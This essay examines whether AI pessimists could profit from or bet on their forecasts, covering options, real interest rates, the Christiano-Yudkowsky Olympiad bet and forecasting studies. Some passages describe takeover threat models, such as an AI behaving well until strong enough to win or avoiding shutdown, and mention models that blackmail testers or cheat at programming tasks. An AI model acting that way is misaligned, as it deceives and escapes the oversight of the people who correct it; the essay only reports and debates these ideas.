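Puts are ambiguous too. The people with the most obvious reason to buy them think that AI companies are overvalued and will disappoint. *Nvidia and other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (Choe, 2026) describes a "brutal sell-off" of AI shares in November 2026. Puts on those shares would have gained value whatever caused the fall. Someone who knew only that a woman owned such puts would more naturally take her for a sceptic about AI than for a person who thinks it might kill her. Few private savers of any opinion buy puts, so owning none reveals very little about a pessimist's beliefs.

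### Timing and warning

Many pessimists say they can't buy puts because they don't know when the trouble will come. In *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen answered that someone who expects calamities within ten years, and sees growing evidence of them, should buy some puts anyway. That person doesn't need a ten-year contract, because they can buy a new put whenever the old one expires.

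The arithmetic supports him when the buyer is confident of a crash. At $6,000 a year, and ignoring interest, a payment of $145,000 covers 24 years of puts. Someone who was sure the index would halve within a decade would make money whichever year it happened. But if she gave it a 10% chance, she would spend up to $60,000 for an expected payment of $14,500, plus anything the puts paid in ordinary crashes. One investor who looked for protection against an AI disaster between four and twenty years away found nothing suitable. A fund that gains when prices become more volatile had lost 90% of its value in about five years.

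Cowen also answered objections from Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that often covers AI risk. One was that a pessimist may not know which shares to short. Cowen replied that if this is a serious problem, the danger can't be very systemic. An index put largely avoids the problem, since it pays out when shares in general fall.

Cowen's challenge depends on the claim that most bad scenarios pass through a period of visible trouble, when a pessimist can sell her puts at a profit. Someone on Twitter objected that AI systems would control all infrastructure before any humans began to worry. Cowen replied that this person was already worrying. He argued that if the evidence will build up in public, for instance through cyberattacks, investors will notice it too. If it will never persuade anyone else, he asked why this person found it so convincing.

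That is a good question for anyone who says the evidence is already overwhelming. It is less of a problem for a pessimist who expects a dangerous AI to behave well until it is strong enough to win. She relies on reasoning about what such a system would do, and if she is right, investors may have little evidence to see.

Even if investors notice the danger, share prices may not fall far, because companies could make record profits from AI while it becomes more dangerous. Cowen's example of a realistic harm is $100 billion in added cybersecurity costs. That is about a third of 1% of America's yearly output, and it would not by itself push the index down by 30%.

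Cowen adds that if the world ends suddenly, someone who bought puts out of her savings will not have reduced her standard of living. This is true if she would otherwise have left the money in the bank. But if she would have spent it or given it to a group like PauseAI, she gave up something she valued to buy the puts.

### The argument from real interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) look at interest rates because share prices are hard to interpret. They explain that extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth could move their price either way, because companies would earn more but higher interest rates would make those future earnings worth less today. Real interest rates should rise in both cases, because people who expect to be either very rich or dead have less reason to save. With less savings available,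 borrowers must offer higher rates to attract them.

Economists often write this relationship as

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth rate of consumption. The term *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. The term *σ* measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a mixture of lean and rich years. In the example Chow and colleagues give, *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1. Growth of 2% a year then implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

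A risk of extinction raises *ρ*, the rate of time preference. If lenders think there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, and otherwise expect no change in their incomes, they should demand $20 next year for every $10 they lend today. A 50% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 7% a year, which would add roughly seven percentage points to the real interest rate if all savers believed in it.

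Actual rates were far lower. Chow and colleagues took them from inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%, so its buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power.

They then built a model of what rates would be if investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the model, such AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year. With no prospect of such AI, the 30-year real rate would be 2.8%.

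| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors considered transformative AI within ten years very unlikely. The researchers thought this should probably make everyone else more doubtful too.

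The chance of extinction has little effect on the real interest rate the model predicts. With a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, the predicted rate is 5.8% if such AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone. So even if the argument is sound, real interest rates can indicate how soon investors expect AI to transform the world, but they give little indication of whether investors expect to survive it.

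The evidence is better for the growth half of the argument than for the extinction half. Chow and colleagues found that countries with higher real rates tended to grow faster afterwards, and confirmed the link using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. For extinction, they had to rely on studies of individuals who learned they would live longer or die sooner. After a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills by about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that a shorter expected life can reduce saving and investment, but not that bond markets respond to a risk of extinction.

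The prospect of a disaster that leaves survivors probably lowers real interest rates, because people save more to prepare for it. A pessimist who expects AI to wreck the economy without killing everyone might therefore predict lower rates, and so should not make the bet that Chow and colleagues propose.

Their bet is to short long-term government bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. A bond's duration is roughly the average number of years until its owner gets paid, and its price falls by about that many per cent for each percentage point that rates rise. One fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds had a duration of 20 years, so a three-point rise would cut its value by about 60%. They warned that rates might fall first and force the investor out of the trade. She would also never collect if AI killed everyone overnight. Their other suggestion, to borrow cheaply and spend the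 money now, avoids this second risk but depends on finding a willing lender.

### Yudkowsky's reply

According to Yudkowsky, even someone who knew for certain that the world would end in 2030 couldn't count on making money by shorting bonds.

His argument starts from how traders profit from foresight. A trader who foresees a drought buys wheat, waits for the harvest to fail, and sells once everyone else can see the shortage. Wheat prices can rise before the drought because traders expect others to agree with them later and pay more. After human extinction, nobody is left to agree with a trader who predicted it, or to pay him.

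He can therefore profit only if other investors come to expect extinction early enough for prices to move and for him to spend the money. Yudkowsky finds this very unlikely, because people usually agree about an event only after it happens, and rarely two to four years before. He also says that a professional bond trader who hears the case for extinction and bets on it will die without being rich for long if he is right, and will embarrass himself and may lose his job if he is wrong.

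Suppose the proposed trade, shorting a bond fund, gains $60 if investors come to expect AI to transform or end the world within four years, and loses $5 otherwise. The trade breaks even on average if there is a 5/65 chance, or about 8%, that investors will come to expect this. Someone who was certain that everyone would die in 2030, but gave only a 3% chance that investors would expect it beforehand, would calculate an average loss of about $3.

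Yudkowsky concludes that low interest rates show only that traders don't expect most people to believe, within the next few years, that extinction is imminent. He thinks those traders are right, and that low rates are almost no evidence about whether extinction will happen.

He also doubts that anyone can predict how interest rates would respond. If everyone expected to die, people would want to borrow, but lenders might stop lending. He points to the coronavirus pandemic, when knowing about the virus early didn't help anyone foresee how steeply share prices would rebound after the Federal Reserve intervened. Some people profited by buying puts before the crash, but he regards that as a much simpler bet than one on interest rates. The example partly supports Cowen, since it shows that puts can reward people who see a disaster coming before other investors do, provided those investors live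 to see it.

Savers could in principle raise interest rates without waiting for other investors to agree, by selling their bonds and spending the money. But institutions such as pension funds own much of the bond market, and their managers must keep providing for payments due in 2045 even if they personally expect to be dead by then. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* added that firms pay analysts to find mispriced shares, but nobody will pay one to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% when the only resulting advice to a client would be to spend more.

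Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They wrote that a pessimist who refuses their bet must expect a very sudden takeover and seriously doubt how well markets use information. Yudkowsky answered that the second requirement was easy to meet, since investors had been slow to react even to the pandemic, when there was money to be made and everyone would eventually know who had been right.

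Other critics of Yudkowsky's reply object to the first requirement. One critic thought it quite likely that growth and danger would both increase for some time before any takeover, with AI helping terrorists or contributing to wars. Interest rates would probably rise in that period, and people who had shorted bonds could profit. On this view, Yudkowsky explains why rates might be low if the economy stays normal until the day everyone dies, but not why they would be low if a boom comes first.

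Pessimists who agree with Chivers and Yglesias therefore can't rely entirely on Yudkowsky's argument. If they expect a visible boom, they should expect other investors to see it too, so an early bet on it can make money. But that bet would only be on the boom, and many optimists would also make it. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for the part of the pessimists' forecast that optimists reject.

### Prices since 2023

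The S&P 500 ended 2022 at about 3,840 and had risen by about 90% by 4 December 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, which holds more technology companies, had more than doubled, to 24,689 on 2 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

The table compares three trades from the start of 2023. It assumes the put buyer paid $6,000 each January for a one-year put with a strike price 30% below the index and held it until it expired. The bond result uses the 20-year duration given above.

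| Trade | Approximate result |
|---|---|
| $100,000 in the S&P 500 | Gain of $90,000 by December 2026, before dividends |
| $6,000 a year on puts | Loss of $24,000 |
| $100,000 short in long-term inflation-linked bonds | Gain of $23,000 by March 2026, before costs |

The people who told Yglesias to buy AI shares have been right about the boom so far. Their success is evidence that they understood where AI was heading, but it can't show that they are right about extinction. The loss on the puts is equally weak evidence against them, because the pessimist who thought AI added a 1% yearly chance of a crash was also 96% confident that AI would not cause one in these four years. Since the index nearly doubled, a pessimist who put $100,000 in it and also bought the puts, as Cowen recommends, would still have gained about $66,000.

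Real interest rates have also risen, but much less than they would if belief in imminent transformation were widespread. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least twenty years. He said this was far below what he would expect if investors shared Silicon Valley's forecasts. The ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It reached 2.653% at an auction in September 2026, the highest since 2008, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026).

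Taken literally, the model of Chow and colleagues could explain the rise of about 1.15 points in the 30-year rate if investors had gone from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. Halperin, however, thought the central bank's fight against inflation was the likelier cause, and CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* linked higher yields in 2026 to fears of inflation and a rate increase. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year yields since late February was in real rates, so higher expected inflation can't account for it directly. Even a much smaller AI boom might warrant higher rates than these. Klein's *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026) argued from the experience of the 1990s that real rates were too low for a lasting rise in productivity growth.

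Economists have tried to isolate the effect of AI by studying how bond yields move around AI news. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were largest around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus brought forward their predictions for general AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, examined estimates of the long-run real interest rate, which had risen by about one percentage point since 2020. These estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI news, so Christensen and Rudebusch concluded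 that such news does not explain the rise.

Chow and colleagues would predict the opposite if each release made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and an economy so abundant that money hardly matters. It would be strange if faster AI progress persuaded investors that both were less likely.

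Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which investors do expect faster growth. The gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy people who save much of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on Cowen's blog, describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If Maresca is right, a pessimist who correctly predicted an AI boom and shorted government bonds could still lose money.

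## Looking for bets that settle before any catastrophe

A bet that settles in a year or two avoids most of the trouble with money, because both sides expect to be alive to spend their winnings. Optimists therefore ask why pessimists don't offer more of them. A critic on LessWrong argued that a theory of intelligence that implies a 99% chance of doom should also yield some confident and unusual predictions about the years before it. The critic compared this to predicting an asteroid impact. Someone who has calculated that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next month, and most people would look for it there before acting on the warning.

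Pessimists usually reply that the dispute is about what happens once AI surpasses humans, and that both sides expect much the same until then. Yudkowsky has said he expects roughly business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end. Like his opponents, he would forecast the next few years by extending current trends.

The table gives an invented example of two people who agree about everything until AI surpasses humans.

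| Claim | Pessimist's credence | Optimist's credence |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system passes a certain programming test by the end of 2027 | 60% | 60% |
| AI surpasses humans at almost all intellectual work by 2035 | 70% | 70% |
| If it does, it kills everyone | 90% | 1% |
| AI surpasses humans by 2035 and kills everyone | 63% | 0.7% |

Their probabilities on the last line differ by a factor of ninety, but they can't bet on the programming test because both give a pass a 60% chance. Whoever bets on a pass wants odds that break even below 60%, and whoever bets against it wants odds that break even above 60%, so no odds suit both. If the pessimist turns down a bet on the test, that is no evidence that she is insincere about extinction.

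A small disagreement would make a bet possible, but the result would be only weak evidence about whom to trust. Suppose the optimist thinks a pass is only 55% likely. If the pessimist stakes $57.50 against the optimist's $42.50, each expects to gain $2.50. After a pass, an observer who had trusted the two equally would trust the pessimist slightly more, by 52% to 48%. If she also trusted the pessimist slightly more about extinction, her estimate of its probability would rise from about 32% to 33%.

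This defence works only for pessimists who share their opponents' near-term forecasts. Someone who expects superhuman AI by 2030 disagrees with someone who expects it in 2080 about much of what will happen soon, so some pessimists have bet on growth, jobs and capabilities. It was harder to find a bet for Yudkowsky because he has mostly avoided giving dates.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

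The longest search on record for such a bet was by Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both worry about AI. Christiano, a researcher who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, has put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in five. In September 2021 the two began arguing about *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay Christiano had written in 2018. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy visibly before it became able to take over. Specifically, he thought world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, and he gave about a 30% chance that it wouldn't. Yudkowsky thought the decisive advance could come with little economic warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the disagreement to a 2008 debate in which Hanson took the gradual side.

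Yudkowsky kept saying that people who think like Christiano get surprised by reality. Christiano thought this was nonsense and offered to bet on whatever Yudkowsky liked. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky then spent several conversations looking for a question to bet on.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who was helping them, made the most practical proposal. Christiano would use past trends to predict how larger models would score on a basket of AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. Yudkowsky would bet that more than an agreed number of those trends would break upward within two or three years. Yudkowsky declined because he expected developers to tune their models to the tests, which would keep the scores on trend even if something more important had changed. He also expected that he and Christiano would look up the same graph and make the same prediction, each seeing the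 trend as support for his own theory. He would have preferred to bet on how intelligent the models seemed to people, but he thought that was much harder to measure.

Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to name questions on which he would bet against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Christiano replied that he would bet on any question about machine learning, and that Yudkowsky was welcome to copy the superforecasters' forecasts. Someone pointed the two men to a tournament on Metaculus, but they didn't agree on a question from it.

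Yudkowsky next suggested events that would make him concede ground. If a company spent $10 trillion training one model, or if ordinary good programmers earned $20 million a year, the world would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own. He admitted that these events could only count in Christiano's favor, since Christiano had never said they would happen soon and so couldn't lose if they didn't. When he asked for a similar list, Christiano said he would be troubled by an AI that could run a factory for building factories while the economy barely noticed, or by one that could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it stayed small.

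Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a bet on the size of technical jumps. Christiano said he would be surprised if one clever idea helped more than quadrupling the computing power, and more surprised each year as the field grew. Yudkowsky expected more jumps of that size. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, had matched earlier translation systems using a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power, and Christiano conceded that this counted against him. He agreed that if DeepMind made a tenfold gain over its sister laboratory Google Brain on translation in the following year, that would be "a significant strike against Paul". But both doubted that companies would publish the figures needed to settle a bet, and they hadn't agreed which fields were crowded enough for Christiano's prediction to apply.

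When Christiano and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion in November 2021, a new result happened to test their disagreement. A system called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from far less practice than its predecessors. Yudkowsky thought that this, if true, flatly contradicted Christiano's view. Christiano answered that the field had improved by factors of about four and two in earlier years, so the estimated fourfold gain was not unusual. DeepMind then published similar results, which suggested that no outsider had pulled far ahead. Three weeks after raising the example, Yudkowsky told Christiano "you win a Bayes point", meaning that the episode was some evidence for Christiano's view.

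Christiano also gave forecasts for 2024 on request. He expected machine translation to be very good but earn little money, and Yudkowsky also expected little profit in it. They differed about romantic chatbots. Christiano would have been surprised if these brought in $1 billion a year before self-driving cars brought in $10 billion. Yudkowsky guessed that chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves freely, but he worried that self-driving cars might earn $10 billion in some restricted use that existing technology allowed. They took the discussion no further. Christiano's offer to bet on several years of very fast growth before 2045 had a different problem, because Yudkowsky could hardly win early unless the world was visibly about to end.

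### The Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which some of the world's best school students get nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds, revised his guesses considerably, and settled on 8%.

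They staked no money. In February 2022 Christiano published the two forecasts with a scoring rule. The winner earns credit in bits, equal to the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two men gave to what happened. Each bit doubles the winner's weight relative to the loser's.

If an AI won gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

If none did: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13, or about 1/8 bit, to Christiano

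An observer who had trusted the two men equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano in the first case, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky in the second. Yudkowsky stood to win more because he was backing the less likely outcome. By their own probabilities, Yudkowsky expected to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 = 0.05 bits, and Christiano expected to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.04 bits.

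A reader objected that neither man had thought much about the question, so doubling anyone's weight over it was far too strong, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice about weights to a footnote, but kept the arithmetic. He also invited Yudkowsky to raise his figure if he really thought gold was more likely, so that Yudkowsky would lose more credit if it didn't happen, but Yudkowsky's forecast stayed at 16%.

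The wording of the bet caused more trouble than the scoring. An existing competition for AI systems, the IMO Grand Challenge, required developers to release their program publicly before the contest began. Yudkowsky thought a rule like that could hide a real advance, so his forecast was about whether the technical capability existed. Christiano would have preferred to bet on the hardest problem of the year, which he gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving. He worried that an AI could win a gold medal by luck, because computers can grind through many geometry problems and inequalities that people find hard, and one of the four contests might happen to suit them. A former contestant pointed out that in 2015 a specialised program might have solved the five easiest problems but made no progress on the sixth.

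In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental language models had each solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Official Olympiad graders marked Google's answers. OpenAI didn't take part officially and had three former medallists mark its own. Neither company had released its model beforehand, so the results didn't meet the Grand Challenge's rule, but they showed the capability Yudkowsky had forecast, and a reader of Christiano's post said so at once. The two men had nothing left to negotiate, because they had fixed the scoring in advance and staked no money. Yudkowsky earned his bit on the published terms, though neither man seems to have announced a formal settlement.

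Luck did play a part. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any they had managed. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had so many easy or medium problems. Epoch AI credited the models mainly with reliability, since they produced five complete proofs with a single attempt at each.

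Christiano's lower forecast, for the hardest problem, held up in 2025, when neither model solved problem 6. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved that year's problem 6 in 2024, though it took far longer than the contest allows. Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem also excluded the 2024 problem, because it switched to problem 3 when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. He had said in advance that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his mind somewhat less.

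The bet tested how fast AI would progress at mathematics. Christiano wrote in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and in a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Those are large changes, and they matter for safety because a faster takeoff leaves less time to prepare. But he also called the bet a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. An optimist who expected rapid progress and a good outcome could have taken Yudkowsky's side and won the same bit.

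Another of their questions from 2021 has since been answered. Yudkowsky had suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would fit his picture better than Christiano's if it came before AI transformed the economy. Christiano gave a one in three chance of an automated proof before sustained world growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave a 40% chance of a proof before the end of the world if that was only about five years off, and 65% if it was further away. AI produced a proof in November 2026, with world growth still far below 7%. Under the Olympiad rule, Yudkowsky would have gained between a quarter of a bit and one bit. But they had given odds on slightly different events and never bet on the question, and Christiano had said the next day that such a proof would not surprise him much.

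### Who declined to bet

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner later cited these conversations as an example of how rarely people bet on AI risk. By his account, Christiano had tried to get Yudkowsky to bet, with little or no success. Turner thought the Olympiad question was weak and had little to do with the real disagreement, but he took Christiano much more seriously for being willing to bet.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who had joined the original discussion, said this did not seem like an honest summary. He compared Yudkowsky to someone who can use physics to predict that people will one day send a probe to the Moon but can't say what rockets will look like in five years. According to Bensinger, Christiano was the one who claimed to know how AI would develop along the way, so Yudkowsky had repeatedly asked him for a list of predictions and offered to bet against the list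 as a whole. Turner answered that this left Christiano to take all the risk, and that nobody should get credit for appearing to try.

The original exchange partly supports each of them. When Yudkowsky complained that it was hard to get a bold prediction out of Christiano, Cotra asked, "But Paul offered to bet with you about literally any quantity you choose?" Yudkowsky replied, "I did assume that required an actual disagreement". Christiano said that if Yudkowsky wanted to call his reasoning empirically worthless, "then you ought to be willing to bet about something". He added that if they agreed about everything observable and differed only about advanced AI, that was fine, but then neither could claim that the evidence so far favoured him.

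Yudkowsky gave odds on two hard mathematical questions and was on the better side of both, so Turner was wrong to suggest that he simply refused. But Bensinger's account is too generous to Yudkowsky, because Christiano did supply forecasts when asked, in November if not in September. Yudkowsky had also turned down Cotra's basket, which was very close to the bet against a whole list that Bensinger described.

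A basket is also the natural test for someone who says the future is hard to predict. Suppose Christiano gives a 5% chance of a sudden jump in any one field in any one year, and Yudkowsky gives 10%. Christiano gains 0.078 bits on Yudkowsky in each quiet year, and Yudkowsky gains one bit on Christiano with each jump. If jumps happen 10% of the time, Yudkowsky can expect to finish about 3 bits ahead over 100 independent cases, enough to make an impartial observer trust him eight times as much. If they happen 5% of the time, Christiano can expect to finish about 2.4 bits ahead. The observer would learn almost nothing from a single case. Yudkowsky described the contest in these terms, saying he expected Christiano to win a little credit in most weeks and expected to win more of it back himself once every year or two.

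### What larger groups of forecasters found

Two men might fail to find a good question because they were tired or stubborn, and Yudkowsky complained of feeling "burned and harried" during the search. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, organized a more systematic search. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

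The institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks. The concerned group, all specialists in AI or related risks, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants read and discussed each other's arguments, then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was and how likely they would then think a catastrophe was. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much the two groups expected the answer to narrow their disagreement.

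Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that one of the top questions would close about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 20. That is a meaningful amount for one question, but it would still leave the groups about 19 points apart in 2030.

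Both groups gave close to a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Their forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction or a major fall in population or human wellbeing, were also fairly close, with medians of 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. They disagreed mainly about how quickly the worst outcomes could arrive and whether people would manage to prevent them, and little that happens by 2030 will provide direct evidence on either question.

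This is the best evidence that pessimists are not just making excuses when they say that they and sceptics expect the same things in the near term, because here the sceptics also failed to find a decisive early question. But the group was small, and its members were predicting how they would change their minds, which people may do badly. The concerned participants were also far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and someone who is nearly certain of doom has more room to be moved by good news.

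In 2025 the institute reviewed some near-term forecasts from an earlier, larger tournament held in 2022. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated progress on several benchmarks. These errors suggest that many sceptics disagreed with pessimists about the near term more than the pessimists' usual reply implies, and that some profitable bets on capabilities were available. But the review found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their forecasts of extinction risk.

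### The charge that the theory can't be tested

Some critics conclude that the pessimists' theory is at fault if they can't name an early test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, so they have a commercial interest in this debate.

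The book argues that training will give AI systems strange goals that nobody intended, and that a sufficiently powerful system will kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory of how training shapes goals that also makes predictions about existing models, which could be checked without waiting for a murderous superintelligence. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee that language models would be so easy to make friendly, then said their theory had been compatible with friendly models all along. They compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. He could be planning to poison everyone, they say, but the idea isn't plausible without specific evidence.

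S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, replies that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. On this view, AIs with dangerous goals and AIs with good ones would both behave well for now. The colleague with the cookies is different because he could poison the office today.

Two of the essay's objections are also in tension. It says that the theory makes no predictions about current AI, but also that the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch today's models plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and has done badly, but if it doesn't, the good behaviour of today's models is little evidence against it. The critics' best answer is that the theory's defenders have never committed to either version in advance.

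Kokotajlo has argued that the charge of unfalsifiability applies equally to both sides. In his view, a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to a rival that makes the same predictions, which makes the rival equally unfalsifiable. He compares pessimists to people in a burning room who predict that the fire will spread and then kill the dog. So far they have been right against anyone who said the fire would go out, but events haven't yet tested their disagreement with someone who agrees that it will spread but thinks the dog will live. His opponents answered that this changes the usual meaning of "unfalsifiable". They argued that the theory that the sky is green and the theory that it isn't can both be proved false, but a theory that it could be either color can't.

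Kokotajlo is right that agreement about the near future doesn't favour either side. A forecast of extinction by a set date is also falsifiable, since people can still be alive after that date. But we still need some other reason to believe the forecast. If observations can't yet separate the two sides, 99% confidence in doom has to rest almost entirely on abstract argument, and long chains of such argument have a poor record in new fields. That record is a better reason to doubt extreme confidence in doom than to dismiss a 10% risk, and it is an equally good reason to doubt an optimist who puts the risk at one in ten million.

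Barnett and colleagues make one prediction that pessimists could test. They expect a long middle period in which AI can resist human control in some circumstances but not others, so engineers will see problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that fixes that work on a weak system may fail on one strong enough to defeat humanity, and that people will get only one try with the stronger system. Both sides could therefore expect the same successful fixes for years. But they might disagree about how often a fix made to one model would still work in the next, more capable one, and a bet on that would be much closer to the real dispute than a bet on mathematics.

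Pessimists who decline to bet because they and the optimists expect the same near future can't also count near-term events as evidence for their view, though they don't always accept this. Yudkowsky and Soares list incidents such as models that blackmail people in tests, cheat at programming tasks or encourage users' delusions, and they say these look like what their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all of these things, so the incidents fit a theory of humanlike motives better. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such incidents favour their theory, and that a certain kind of incident was 80% likely in a given year under their theory but 40% likely under the optimists'. An incident would then double the odds in favour of the pessimists, but a year without one would cut those odds to a third of what they were. Both sides should also have been glad to bet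 on it before the year began, with the pessimist staking $60 against the optimist's $40. Christiano made much the same point to Yudkowsky in 2021, saying that if they really agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky could not later cite those years as proof that he had been right.

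## Wording a question so that both sides accept the verdict

Optimists and pessimists who disagree about the next few years still need a question whose answer both will accept on a set date. Forecasters use the term "operationalization" for turning a vague disagreement into such a question. It can fail if the bettors choose a measure that has little to do with their argument or read the same words differently. It can also fail if an agency stops publishing the statistic they chose, or if the loser rejects the judge.

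### Boom or collapse by 2044

In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes negotiating for about a month with Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. Caplan calls that summary of the dispute "vague poetry" and then gives the contract.

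Karnofsky wins $5,000 if real gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it, in any year through 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with consumer prices. Ordinary growth of 3% a year would bring output to 1.8 times its 2024 level by 2044, and reaching four times would take about 7.2% a year. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period.

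The two outcomes belong in one bet because Karnofsky is more confident that something extreme will happen than about which extreme it will be. Suppose someone gives a boom of that size a 12% chance and a collapse an 8% chance. At odds of 5 to 1, he should refuse a bet on either one alone but accept a bet on both together, with an expected gain of 0.2 × $5,000 − 0.8 × $1,000 = $200. But a win for Karnofsky wouldn't by itself support the pessimists, since he would also win if AI made everyone rich. He would win if a nuclear war halved output, too, because the contract doesn't require AI to be the cause. And if AI took control from humans while output only tripled, Caplan would win.

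Karnofsky and Caplan agreed to measure output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky's example is a world where uncontrolled AI systems build huge amounts of material in space for their own purposes. This output might not appear in any country's statistics, but Caplan promises to count it. That brings the bet closer to what pessimists fear, but Caplan would find the output hard to value, because statisticians mostly use market prices and nobody would be buying what these machines made.

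Caplan is also the judge. If he decides against himself, he pays $5,000 instead of receiving $1,000 and spoils a betting record he is proud of. The wording partly offsets this incentive, because Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely "plausible" that some year qualified, so Karnofsky should get the benefit of the doubt in a close case. One reader joked that output would stop at 3.99 times its 2024 level, "like your EU bet". Caplan had bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won because Britain left on 31 January 2020.

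Karnofsky stakes $1,000 to win $5,000, so his break-even probability is 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. That figure assumes both men live to settle the bet. If either dies first, a backup judge chosen by Caplan declares an official winner but nobody pays, so human extinction would cancel the bet.

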